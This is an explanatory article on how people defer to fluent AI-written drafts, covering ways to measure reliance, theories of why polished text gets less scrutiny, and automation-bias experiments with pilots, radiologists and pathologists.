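# Deference to Fluent AI Drafts and Opinionated Writing Assistants

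## What counts as deferring to a draft, and how it is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write the first version of many emails, reports, clinical notes and official letters. A person then approves, edits or rejects the draft. People defer to a draft when they accept what it says instead of judging it for themselves. Two worries drive the research. Readers may check a draft less because it reads well, and an opinionated assistant, one whose suggestions favour one side of a question, may change what its users say and perhaps what they think. Researchers take much of their vocabulary from older studies of pilots and doctors working with automated aids, and their main experimental design from the psychology of advice.

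Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office reads a draft letter refusing a claim and approves it. The letter is clear, courteous and correct, except that it gives the claimant 14 days to appeal when the rules allow 28. A claimant who believes it may give up on day 15, with almost two weeks left. The office relies on the caseworker for scrutiny, which is the checking a person does before accepting a draft. An observer can see scrutiny in the time she spends, the edits she makes and the errors she catches.

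Three caseworkers might do this for different reasons. Ruth misremembers the rule and would have typed "14 days" herself, so she agrees with the draft, and it did not cause her mistake. Omar compared several hundred earlier drafts with the rule book, found no errors, and decided on that basis to pass routine letters. Dana knows the right deadline, but the letter read well and she did not stop to check the number. Strictly speaking, Omar defers too, since he also lets the draft determine what the letter says, but unlike Dana he can give a good reason for trusting it, even though it is wrong here.

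An office that knows only how often its staff approve drafts cannot tell these people apart, or even tell good checking from bad. If five out of 100 drafts contain a serious error, a perfect checker accepts 95 and sends back the five with errors. A bored checker who sends back five at random also accepts 95, but on average misses 4.75 of the five errors.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

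A more useful count takes in whether each draft was right as well as whether the person accepted it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Draft wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or by handing over a decision one ought to keep. Overreliance is therefore a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that doesn't always match behavior. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser but reject a particular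 recommendation. A questionnaire about trust is thus a poor substitute for observing what people do.

According to the table, Omar overrelied. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading people this way. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart beforehand. They prefer to grade the strategy. Reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when they should expect the machine to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. By that standard, Omar may have done nothing wrong. The objection seems strongest where errors can't be detected in advance. It is weaker for the letter, because a quick look at the rule book would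 have exposed the mistake, and because accepting drafts on their past record can never make the office's letters better than the machine's. Experimenters, who know which answers are wrong, commonly grade by outcome.

The older term for the underlying habit is automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes the standard definition, in which people use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two errors that result from it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Signing "14 days" is a commission error. The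 caseworker would have made an omission error if the software had given her a list of points to check that left out the deadline, and she had not looked at the deadline for that reason. With text the two errors overlap, because a draft both recommends wording and directs attention.

### The advice experiment

Psychologists used the judge-advisor system to measure how far people follow others well before anyone applied it to AI. A person (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and estimates again. The advisor can also be an algorithm. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice labelled as coming either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people, and estimated again. Only the label differed, so any difference in how much participants changed their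 estimates came from what they believed about the source.

The usual score is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. The weight on the advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives 1.

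Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe problems with this formula in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and there is no score. If the first estimate is 400 km and the advice is 500 km, a person who moves away to 300 km scores −1, and one who overshoots to 600 km scores 2. Researchers often trim such values to fit between 0 and 1, which can distort the average. An alternative formula divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. This score always stays between 0 and 1 but ignores direction, so moving from 400 km to either 300 km or about 433 km scores one third, though only the second move is towards the advice.

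The mean weight given to advice in these studies is typically about 0.3, which fits the finding in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) that people weight their own opinion above the adviser's. But a mean can conceal a mixture of strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* warns, citing the psychologists Soll and Larrick. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it whole, the mean is 0.3, even though nobody moved 30 per cent of the way. For anyone worried about deference, the share of people who adopt the advice whole matters much more than the mean.

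The weight of advice also doesn't show whether following the advice was a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway toward advice is generally rational when it is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. A sensible person would move further if the adviser were much better. The score measures influence, and calling that influence excessive requires a separate argument about how good the advice was.

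### Two reliance rates

For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that many recent studies use. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong adopt correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Both rates leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because the advice only confirmed what the person already thought.

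Say a caseworker handles 100 letters, each of which must give a deadline of 14 or 28 days. For each one, she works out the deadline from the file, sees the AI's draft, then decides on the final version. The figures below are invented.

| Her first answer | Draft | Letters | Final version right | Final version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
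| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In 30 letters, she was wrong and the draft was right. She switched to the right answer in 18 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.6. In another 15, she was right and the draft was wrong. She kept her answer in 6 of those, so her relative self-reliance is 6/15 = 0.4. Someone who accepts every draft scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while someone who ignores every draft scores the reverse. Both measures are reported because only someone who can tell good drafts from bad scores high on both.

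Simpler scores give quite different results on the same data. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compares several of them. The agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the machine's, is 82 per cent here, but she and the draft agreed from the start on 55 of those 82 letters. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which she adopted the machine's answer, is 27 out of 45, or 60 per cent, and counts 18 good switches and 9 bad ones alike. The drafts helped her raise her accuracy from 65 letters to 74, but signing all of them unread would have produced 80 correct letters. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the label "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so her reliance does not qualify.

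Even the rate of overreliance depends on how it is defined. She accepted 14 of the 20 wrong drafts, or 70 per cent. Excluding the five letters she would have got wrong anyway, the rate is 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues measure automation bias by counting correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. There are nine here, which is 9 per cent of all letters but 60 per cent of the letters where it could have happened. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten scored only whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, while ten used the paired rates. Figures from the two groups are not directly comparable.

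Splitting the score also makes a misleading improvement easier to spot. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often than without them.

### Judging first or seeing the draft first

Both rates require a first judgement, which is the main difficulty in applying them to drafts. Without one, an experimenter who sees a person sign "14 days" cannot tell Ruth from Dana. So 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide before they saw the advice, and only four showed the advice from the outset (some did both). At the benefits office, the caseworker sees the draft first, and nobody asks what she would have written without it.

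The order in which people judge and see the draft probably also affects the result. Someone who has already worked out "28 days" will notice if a letter says 14, but someone who reads the 14 first may never form her own view. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people who saw an AI's explanation before deciding gave it too much weight. Two-step experiments may therefore understate deference in ordinary approval work. But judging first also has a drawback. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, argue that people's own opinions are a main obstacle to using other people's opinions efficiently, and they tested this by keeping some participants from forming a prior estimate of the calories in foods. Judging first may protect people against bad drafts but also make them too slow to accept good ones.

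Some studies get a baseline without asking for a judgement moments before the advice. Rosbach and colleagues had their pathologists assess the same images alone and then, after a two-week gap, with the AI. Skitka gave one group of students a monitoring aid that stayed silent on six of 100 events, gave another group no aid, and compared how many of those six events each group missed. The comparison is essential because people also miss things unaided. When Lyell and colleagues had medical students prescribe from scenarios that each contained one genuine error, the students missed it 49 per cent of the time with no computer support and 78 per cent with faulty support. Only the difference, about 29 percentage points, can count as the faulty system's effect. A comparison between groups or conditions cannot show which person deferred on which case.

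### Text with no single right answer

Most of what people ask an AI to draft can't be judged simply right or wrong, as a deadline can. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may keep a draft's structure and reject its claims, or accept one sentence and doubt the next, and that a long exchange with a chatbot may have no single moment of acceptance. An AI can also influence a user through framing and word choice, without explicitly recommending anything. When it does make a recommendation, a person can share its conclusion and still defer on the reasoning. For example, a caseworker who rightly thinks a claim should fail may sign a refusal that gives bad reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

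An alternative is to measure edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. Dividing by length allows comparison between long and short documents. Edit distance is easy to compute, but it measures how much work people put into editing better than how carefully they checked the draft. In a letter of 1,500 characters, correcting "14" to "28" changes about 0.1% of the text. Someone who rephrases every sentence but leaves the 14 in place will look far more careful by this measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, and recording whether people open the sources behind a claim.

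Open-ended writing has no single right answer, but experimenters can create one at a chosen spot by planting an error in the draft and seeing who catches it. The error has to be beyond dispute, so Lyell and colleagues had a panel of clinicians and pharmacists advise on their scenarios. Experimenters should also count false alarms, since a person who objects to everything will catch every planted error. How well someone catches wrong dates may be a poor guide to whether they would spot a weak argument.

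The concern with opinionated assistants is slant, so studies of them need to measure the writer's position. Readers who do not know which texts had machine help can judge which side each text takes and how strongly. Their ratings measure the view expressed in the text. An attitude shift is a change in the view that the writer reports afterwards. Measuring it requires asking the writer separately, because a person can sign an essay in favour of a policy and still oppose it. It also requires a comparison with people who wrote alone or with an assistant leaning the other way, since writing about a subject may itself change minds. Asking only once, straight after the task, cannot show whether the change lasted.

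To show that a draft's polish causes deference, an experiment has to vary the polish while keeping the error or slant fixed. Researchers raise this concern more often than they test it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

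## Why readers might check fluent text less: the theories

Dana, the caseworker who knew the right deadline but signed the letter with the wrong one, might have done so for several reasons. The letter may have felt true because it was easy to read. She may have taken good prose as a sign of care, or started from the draft's "14 days" and not adjusted. Perhaps checking wasn't worth her time, or perhaps she did check but missed the mistake because mistakes had become so rare. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

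### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a text. The theory is that people notice this ease but not its source. Familiar things are usually easy to process, so an easy sentence feels familiar, and a claim that feels familiar seems true. If that is right, making a text easier to read without changing its content should lead people to believe it more and catch fewer of its errors.

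Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in fainter colours such as yellow. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance, and the clear ones somewhat more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for repeating a statement.

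The finding that people believe statements more when colour contrast makes them easier to read has not held up well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments in which colour contrast had no effect on belief, although people did read the high-contrast statements faster. Colour contrast is also very different from prose style. Schmidt and Heck (2023), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, tested something closer to style by writing trivia statements in simple and complex versions. People took longer to read the complex sentences, but in two experiments they believed them just as much. In a third, with improved statements of equal length, people believed the simple versions slightly more.

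Fluent text might also lead readers to think less about a sentence, which is different from believing it. The best-known evidence on thinking comes from Alter and colleagues (2007), whose result appeared in at least three bestselling books. They gave 40 Princeton students three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Students who read the problems in small grey italics solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font. The psychologists argued that people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem, and so think harder.

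Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. They traced the original result to a single problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and only four of 20 in the normal one. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students could solve it, so the original normal-font group probably did unusually badly by chance. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down a little, from 50 seconds to 53, but did not improve their answers. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, reached the same conclusion.

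Song and Schwarz (2008) ran an experiment closer to proofreading, reported in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*. They asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. The Ark was Noah's, not Moses's, but 15 of the 17 students who read the question in a clear font answered "two", compared with eight of the 15 who read it in a hard-to-read font. The students also answered a question with no error in it, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks and banks. Fifteen of 17 got it right in the clear font, but only eight of 15 did in the hard-to-read one. Students who read the harder font seem to have doubted their first answer whether or not it was right.

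Meyer and colleagues asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston the Moses question. Of those who read it in a normal font, 69 per cent answered "two", compared with 66 per cent of those who read it in a hard-to-read font, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they did not warn people that a question might be faulty. Ease of reading may still matter to people who are already looking for mistakes, as a caseworker should be.

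It is also unclear whether AI drafts are especially easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers comparing pairs of texts found the human one easier only about 30 per cent of the time. But *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that machine-written health articles scored as harder to read than human ones. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found longer sentences and words in scientific abstracts with signs of AI help. "Fluent" can mean either easy to read or skilfully written, and the experiments on fonts and colours concern only ease of reading.

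### Polish as a sign of effort and competence

Readers might also check well-written text less because writing well used to take more effort. Economists call a sign of quality a costly signal when it is informative because people who lack the quality find it too hard to fake. The idea comes from Michael Spence's work on job markets. A good cover letter, for example, takes time to write, but less for someone who knows the work.

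Suppose, using invented figures, that human clerks write 1,000 letters, of which 100 contain a serious error. Careful clerks tend both to write well and to get the facts right, so 810 of the 900 correct letters are polished, but only 50 of the 100 faulty ones are. About 6 per cent of the polished letters are then wrong (50 of 860), compared with about 36 per cent of the clumsy ones (50 of 140), so a supervisor short of time is right to read the clumsy letters first. If a machine takes over with the same overall error rate but polishes every letter, each polished letter has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A supervisor who still assumes the chance is 6 per cent will check too little.

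In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this mistake the Fluency Trap. In their experiment, 81 people read true summaries and fluent fabrications. With no cue to help them, the readers couldn't tell the two apart. They rated the fabrications slightly higher on average, 6.28 against 5.78, but chance could easily produce that difference. Polish may not be the reason, since people might do just as badly with clumsy text on a subject they don't know.

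Some readers quickly stop treating good writing as a sign of quality. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with a price. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. After the tools spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. In a simulation of the earlier market with this signal removed entirely, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

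*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform when it launched its own AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52 per cent. The fall began in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers could not see which letters came from the tool, and they discounted tailored letters in general and gave more weight to workers' records.

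Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar pattern in scientific papers. Among papers with no sign of AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. These are correlations, but they don't suggest that reviewers were accepting papers because the prose was impressive. Reviewers, like employers, have reason to look beyond the writing. An employer who chooses badly also has to live with the result, whereas a caseworker may never hear from the claimant who gave up on day 15.

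If readers take polish as a sign of human effort, it should lose that value once they are told that a machine wrote the text. (It is also uncertain whether people generally rate work more highly when it seems to have taken more effort. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the founding experiments, with mixed results.) In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers still gave research abstracts credit for clarity and thoroughness when they believed a machine had written them, though disclosure seemed to matter more for whether they trusted them. Dana already knows that a machine wrote her letter, so if its polish misled her, it was about the machine's competence. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that polish can mislead readers in this way, since language models imitate experts with citations, orderly structure and a confident tone even when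 the models are wrong.

### The draft as a starting point

Polish may matter less than the mere fact that a draft exists. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first value they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. People also tend to leave a default in place, a default being whatever takes effect unless someone changes it. A draft works in both ways. "14 days" is the first number the caseworker sees, and she can leave it with one click, whereas changing it means looking up the rule and typing. A clumsy draft should have much the same pull. (Whether writing from such a start also changes a person's opinions is a separate question, with theories of its own.)

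Records from Freelancer.com fit the idea that people treat an AI draft as a default. Cui and colleagues found that workers sent most AI-written letters with little or no editing. A worker was more likely to get a job offer after spending longer than usual on a draft, so accepting the default may have lost some workers jobs. However, workers probably also took more care with applications for jobs that suited them.

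Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, show how much an AI's answer can change experts' judgments. Radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI, and again with it at least six weeks later. The AI flagged fewer images than they had. When they could see its readings, they withdrew 168 of their own flags and added six. The withdrawals were right in 111 cases, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. Average reading time for the pair of radiologists who assessed each case fell from 21 seconds to 13, though some of that may be due to practice, because the session with AI always came second.

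If people anchor on the machine's answer, they should do better when they see it only after forming their own. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), untrained volunteers searched mammograms for cancers. They missed fewer when they saw the computer's marks after searching than when the marks were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. But Kunar also cites eye-tracking evidence that people cover less of the image on the first pass when they know the computer's marks will follow. A caseworker who expects a draft in a minute might likewise take less care in forming her own view.

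### Checking as a choice

Checking takes time, and it is reasonable to ask whether a given check is worth it. It is when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Ibrahim and colleagues describe models in which people weigh how likely the machine is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error. A check costs the office £2 of staff time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error caught saves £50. The average check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × £50 = £4, so the office should check every letter. If the supplier improves the system until only one draft in 200 contains a serious error, the average check saves 0.005 × 0.8 × £50 = 20p. That is less than the £2 it costs, so the office should stop checking. The table gives the results for 10,000 letters, along with an intermediate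 case.

| Drafts with an error | Errors made | Average saving per check | Worth checking? | Errors sent out | Share of errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | £4.00 | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 1 in 25 | 400 | £1.60 | No | 400 | 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | £0.20 | No | 50 | 100% |

With the best system, claimants receive 50 faulty letters, down from 200, but every error the machine makes now reaches someone, compared with one in five before. Catching 40 of the 50 would cost the office £20,000 in checks, or £500 per error caught. The middle row is more surprising because the machine makes fewer than half as many errors as at first, yet twice as many reach claimants. By the office's own accounts, not checking is still the right policy there, because checking would cost £20,000 and save £16,000.

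The answer depends heavily on whose losses count. If £50 is what a complaint costs the office, it leaves out the claimant, who may lose thousands by missing an appeal. Once an error costs more than £500, checking pays even at one in 200. It also pays if the check is cheap enough. Comparing only the deadline with the rule book might take a few seconds, and anything under 20p is worth spending. (Experiments with explanations test whether people check more when checking is easier.)

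Polish could change this sum by lowering the reader's estimate of the chance of an error, as it did for the supervisor. It could also make errors harder to catch, since an awkward sentence no longer marks where the writer was unsure. If checks caught only 30 per cent of errors, each check would save an average of £1.50 even at one error in ten, and a sensible office would stop checking. Training people to catch more errors might then lead them to check more often.

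If checking is a choice of this kind, people should check more when the stakes rise, and polish should make no difference once they know the error rate and how well their checks work. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, volunteers matching faces did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Their mistakes had no consequences, and the researchers suggest that the volunteers had little incentive to look harder. If so, laboratory tasks may exaggerate how much people defer when errors matter.

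### Rare errors are harder to find

People are more likely to miss things that seldom occur, even when they are looking for them, so ordering everyone to check would not restore the old level of protection. Kunar describes a laboratory study in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when a hundredth did. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report anything.

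Breast screening is an extreme case of searching for something rare. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 test mammograms to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1 per cent of cases. Half of the 100 showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of those. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. The radiologists knew the later session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but one would expect them to try harder in routine work, where they believed the patients were real.

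Part of the effect is a change in how willing people are to flag a problem. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied radiologists working without AI. When half the mammograms showed cancer, the radiologists caught 81 per cent of cancers, against 61 per cent in the original screening, but correctly cleared only 67 per cent of healthy women, against 98 per cent. The researchers think the radiologists had unconsciously adjusted to the costs and benefits of flagging a case. Evans and colleagues point out that doubting an unlikely event is usually wise.

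The effect may well differ in size for letters, because reading a letter is not the same as scanning an image. But suppose that at one error in 200 a caseworker catches 60 per cent of errors rather than 80. Even if the office made her check all 10,000 letters, 20 of the 50 errors would go out instead of 10. In a study where half the drafts contain planted errors, participants will probably catch a larger share of them than they would in a normal week at work.

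### Deferring to a better judge

Deference can still be reasonable. Ibrahim and colleagues discuss "algorithm aversion", the habit of ignoring a good system after seeing it make a mistake. People who do this lose the system's benefits. Relying on memory to overrule a draft helps only if the person is more likely than the machine to be right when the two disagree.

Suppose drafts give the right deadline 99.5 per cent of the time, and a caseworker relying on memory is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that there are only two possible deadlines and that her errors are independent of the drafts' errors. In 20,000 letters, her answer will differ from the draft's 1,090 times. The draft will be right in 995 of those cases and she will be right in 95, so if she always trusted her memory over the draft, she would introduce about ten errors for each one she fixed.

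Drafts that contradict her are still well worth checking. About 9 per cent of them (95 in 1,090) are wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent of all drafts. With the earlier figures, looking up the rule for one of these drafts saves about £3.50 on average and costs £2. If she accepts every draft that matches what she expected and looks up the rule for the rest, she catches about 76 of the 100 errors with 1,090 checks instead of 20,000.

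This works only if she forms an expectation before reading the draft. The policy also depends on the machine's record staying relevant. If the appeal period changes and nobody updates the system, hundreds of letters will contain the same error, and an office that has stopped checking will have no recent record to reveal it. Checking a small random sample would guard against that with little effort.

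Omar compared several hundred drafts with the rule book before he began passing routine letters, and he may now spend as little time on each one as Dana does. An observer could distinguish them by seeing what makes each of them check more carefully. Omar should check more if the error rate rises or the letters start to carry larger sums, but not if the prose gets clumsier while the facts stay as reliable. If clumsier prose alone made Dana check more, that would suggest her trust had rested on the writing. A test would need to vary accuracy as well as polish. It would also need to give people time to learn the system's record, because someone who has mostly read human drafts has good reason at first to take polish as a sign of care.

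## Experiments on following machine advice

Experimenters test whether people follow a machine too readily by making it give wrong advice on purpose and counting how often people follow it. They have done this since the 1990s, first with warnings in simulated cockpits, then with suggested diagnoses, and recently with chatbots. The counts are clear, but the advice is usually a single alert, category or number, so these experiments show little about how good writing influences people.

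### Warnings in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known of the automation studies in 1999. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and named the button to press. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

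Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six. Students could have checked the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

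Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping only once it was wrong on about one event in five.

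The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. People can evidently underrate a system and still follow its advice. Students who made more errors tended to agree more that the aid let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors). But they answered that question afterwards, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

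Professional pilots did no better in a similar test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Caseworkers who are asked whether they checked the deadline may therefore sincerely give a wrong answer.

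In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs missed as many unannounced events as students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to do, just as a second signatory usually has other work.

The flight task probably exaggerates the harm, because students without the aid hardly ever missed those six events. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) screened 13,821 papers from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and kept 74. Pooled results showed that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent in relative terms. If doctors would decide wrongly in 40 cases out of 100 without the software, wrong advice would raise the number to about 50. Most of the research also found that people performed better overall with such systems, as they did in the flight task.

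### Doctors given wrong suggestions

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

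The 11 least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For 11 moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent. Even among the five most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The least experienced were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion that rated the breast as more suspicious than it was.

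The experiment used no AI. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of a new product. A real system may make most of its mistakes on images that people also find hard, or it may make strange ones that a radiologist would spot at once, and the experiment cannot show which. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate for systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate could bias the result either way. It gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious, but they had only 40 images in which to notice that the suggestions were no longer always correct, as they had been for the first ten.

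A more serious problem is that nobody read the images without suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The 60-point gap for the least experienced group therefore includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. If these radiologists would have rated half the images correctly on their own, the harm and the help each account for about 30 points.

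*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why a baseline matters. An AI generated diagnoses during every consultation, but only some of the physicians could see them. When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its diagnosis gave the same wrong one in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). Physicians who could not see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40 per cent), like Ruth, the caseworker who would have typed "14 days" anyway. Without this comparison, an experimenter might have attributed the whole 57 per cent to deference. The remaining difference of about 17 points could be due to chance.

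*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small study of breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service that did include an unaided comparison. Ten readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader caught 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The students had similarly overlooked events that their aid did not announce. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

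Rosbach and colleagues report a much lower figure for their 28 pathology experts, with wrong advice overturning a previously correct assessment at a rate of about 7 per cent. They cite a range of 6 to 11 per cent from earlier medical studies. The 7 per cent is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, which count every wrong answer that followed wrong advice, including any that the radiologist would have given unaided. The AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did.

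### Aversion and appreciation

Other research appears to show the opposite, that people are too quick to reject machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when the model had outperformed a human forecaster. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

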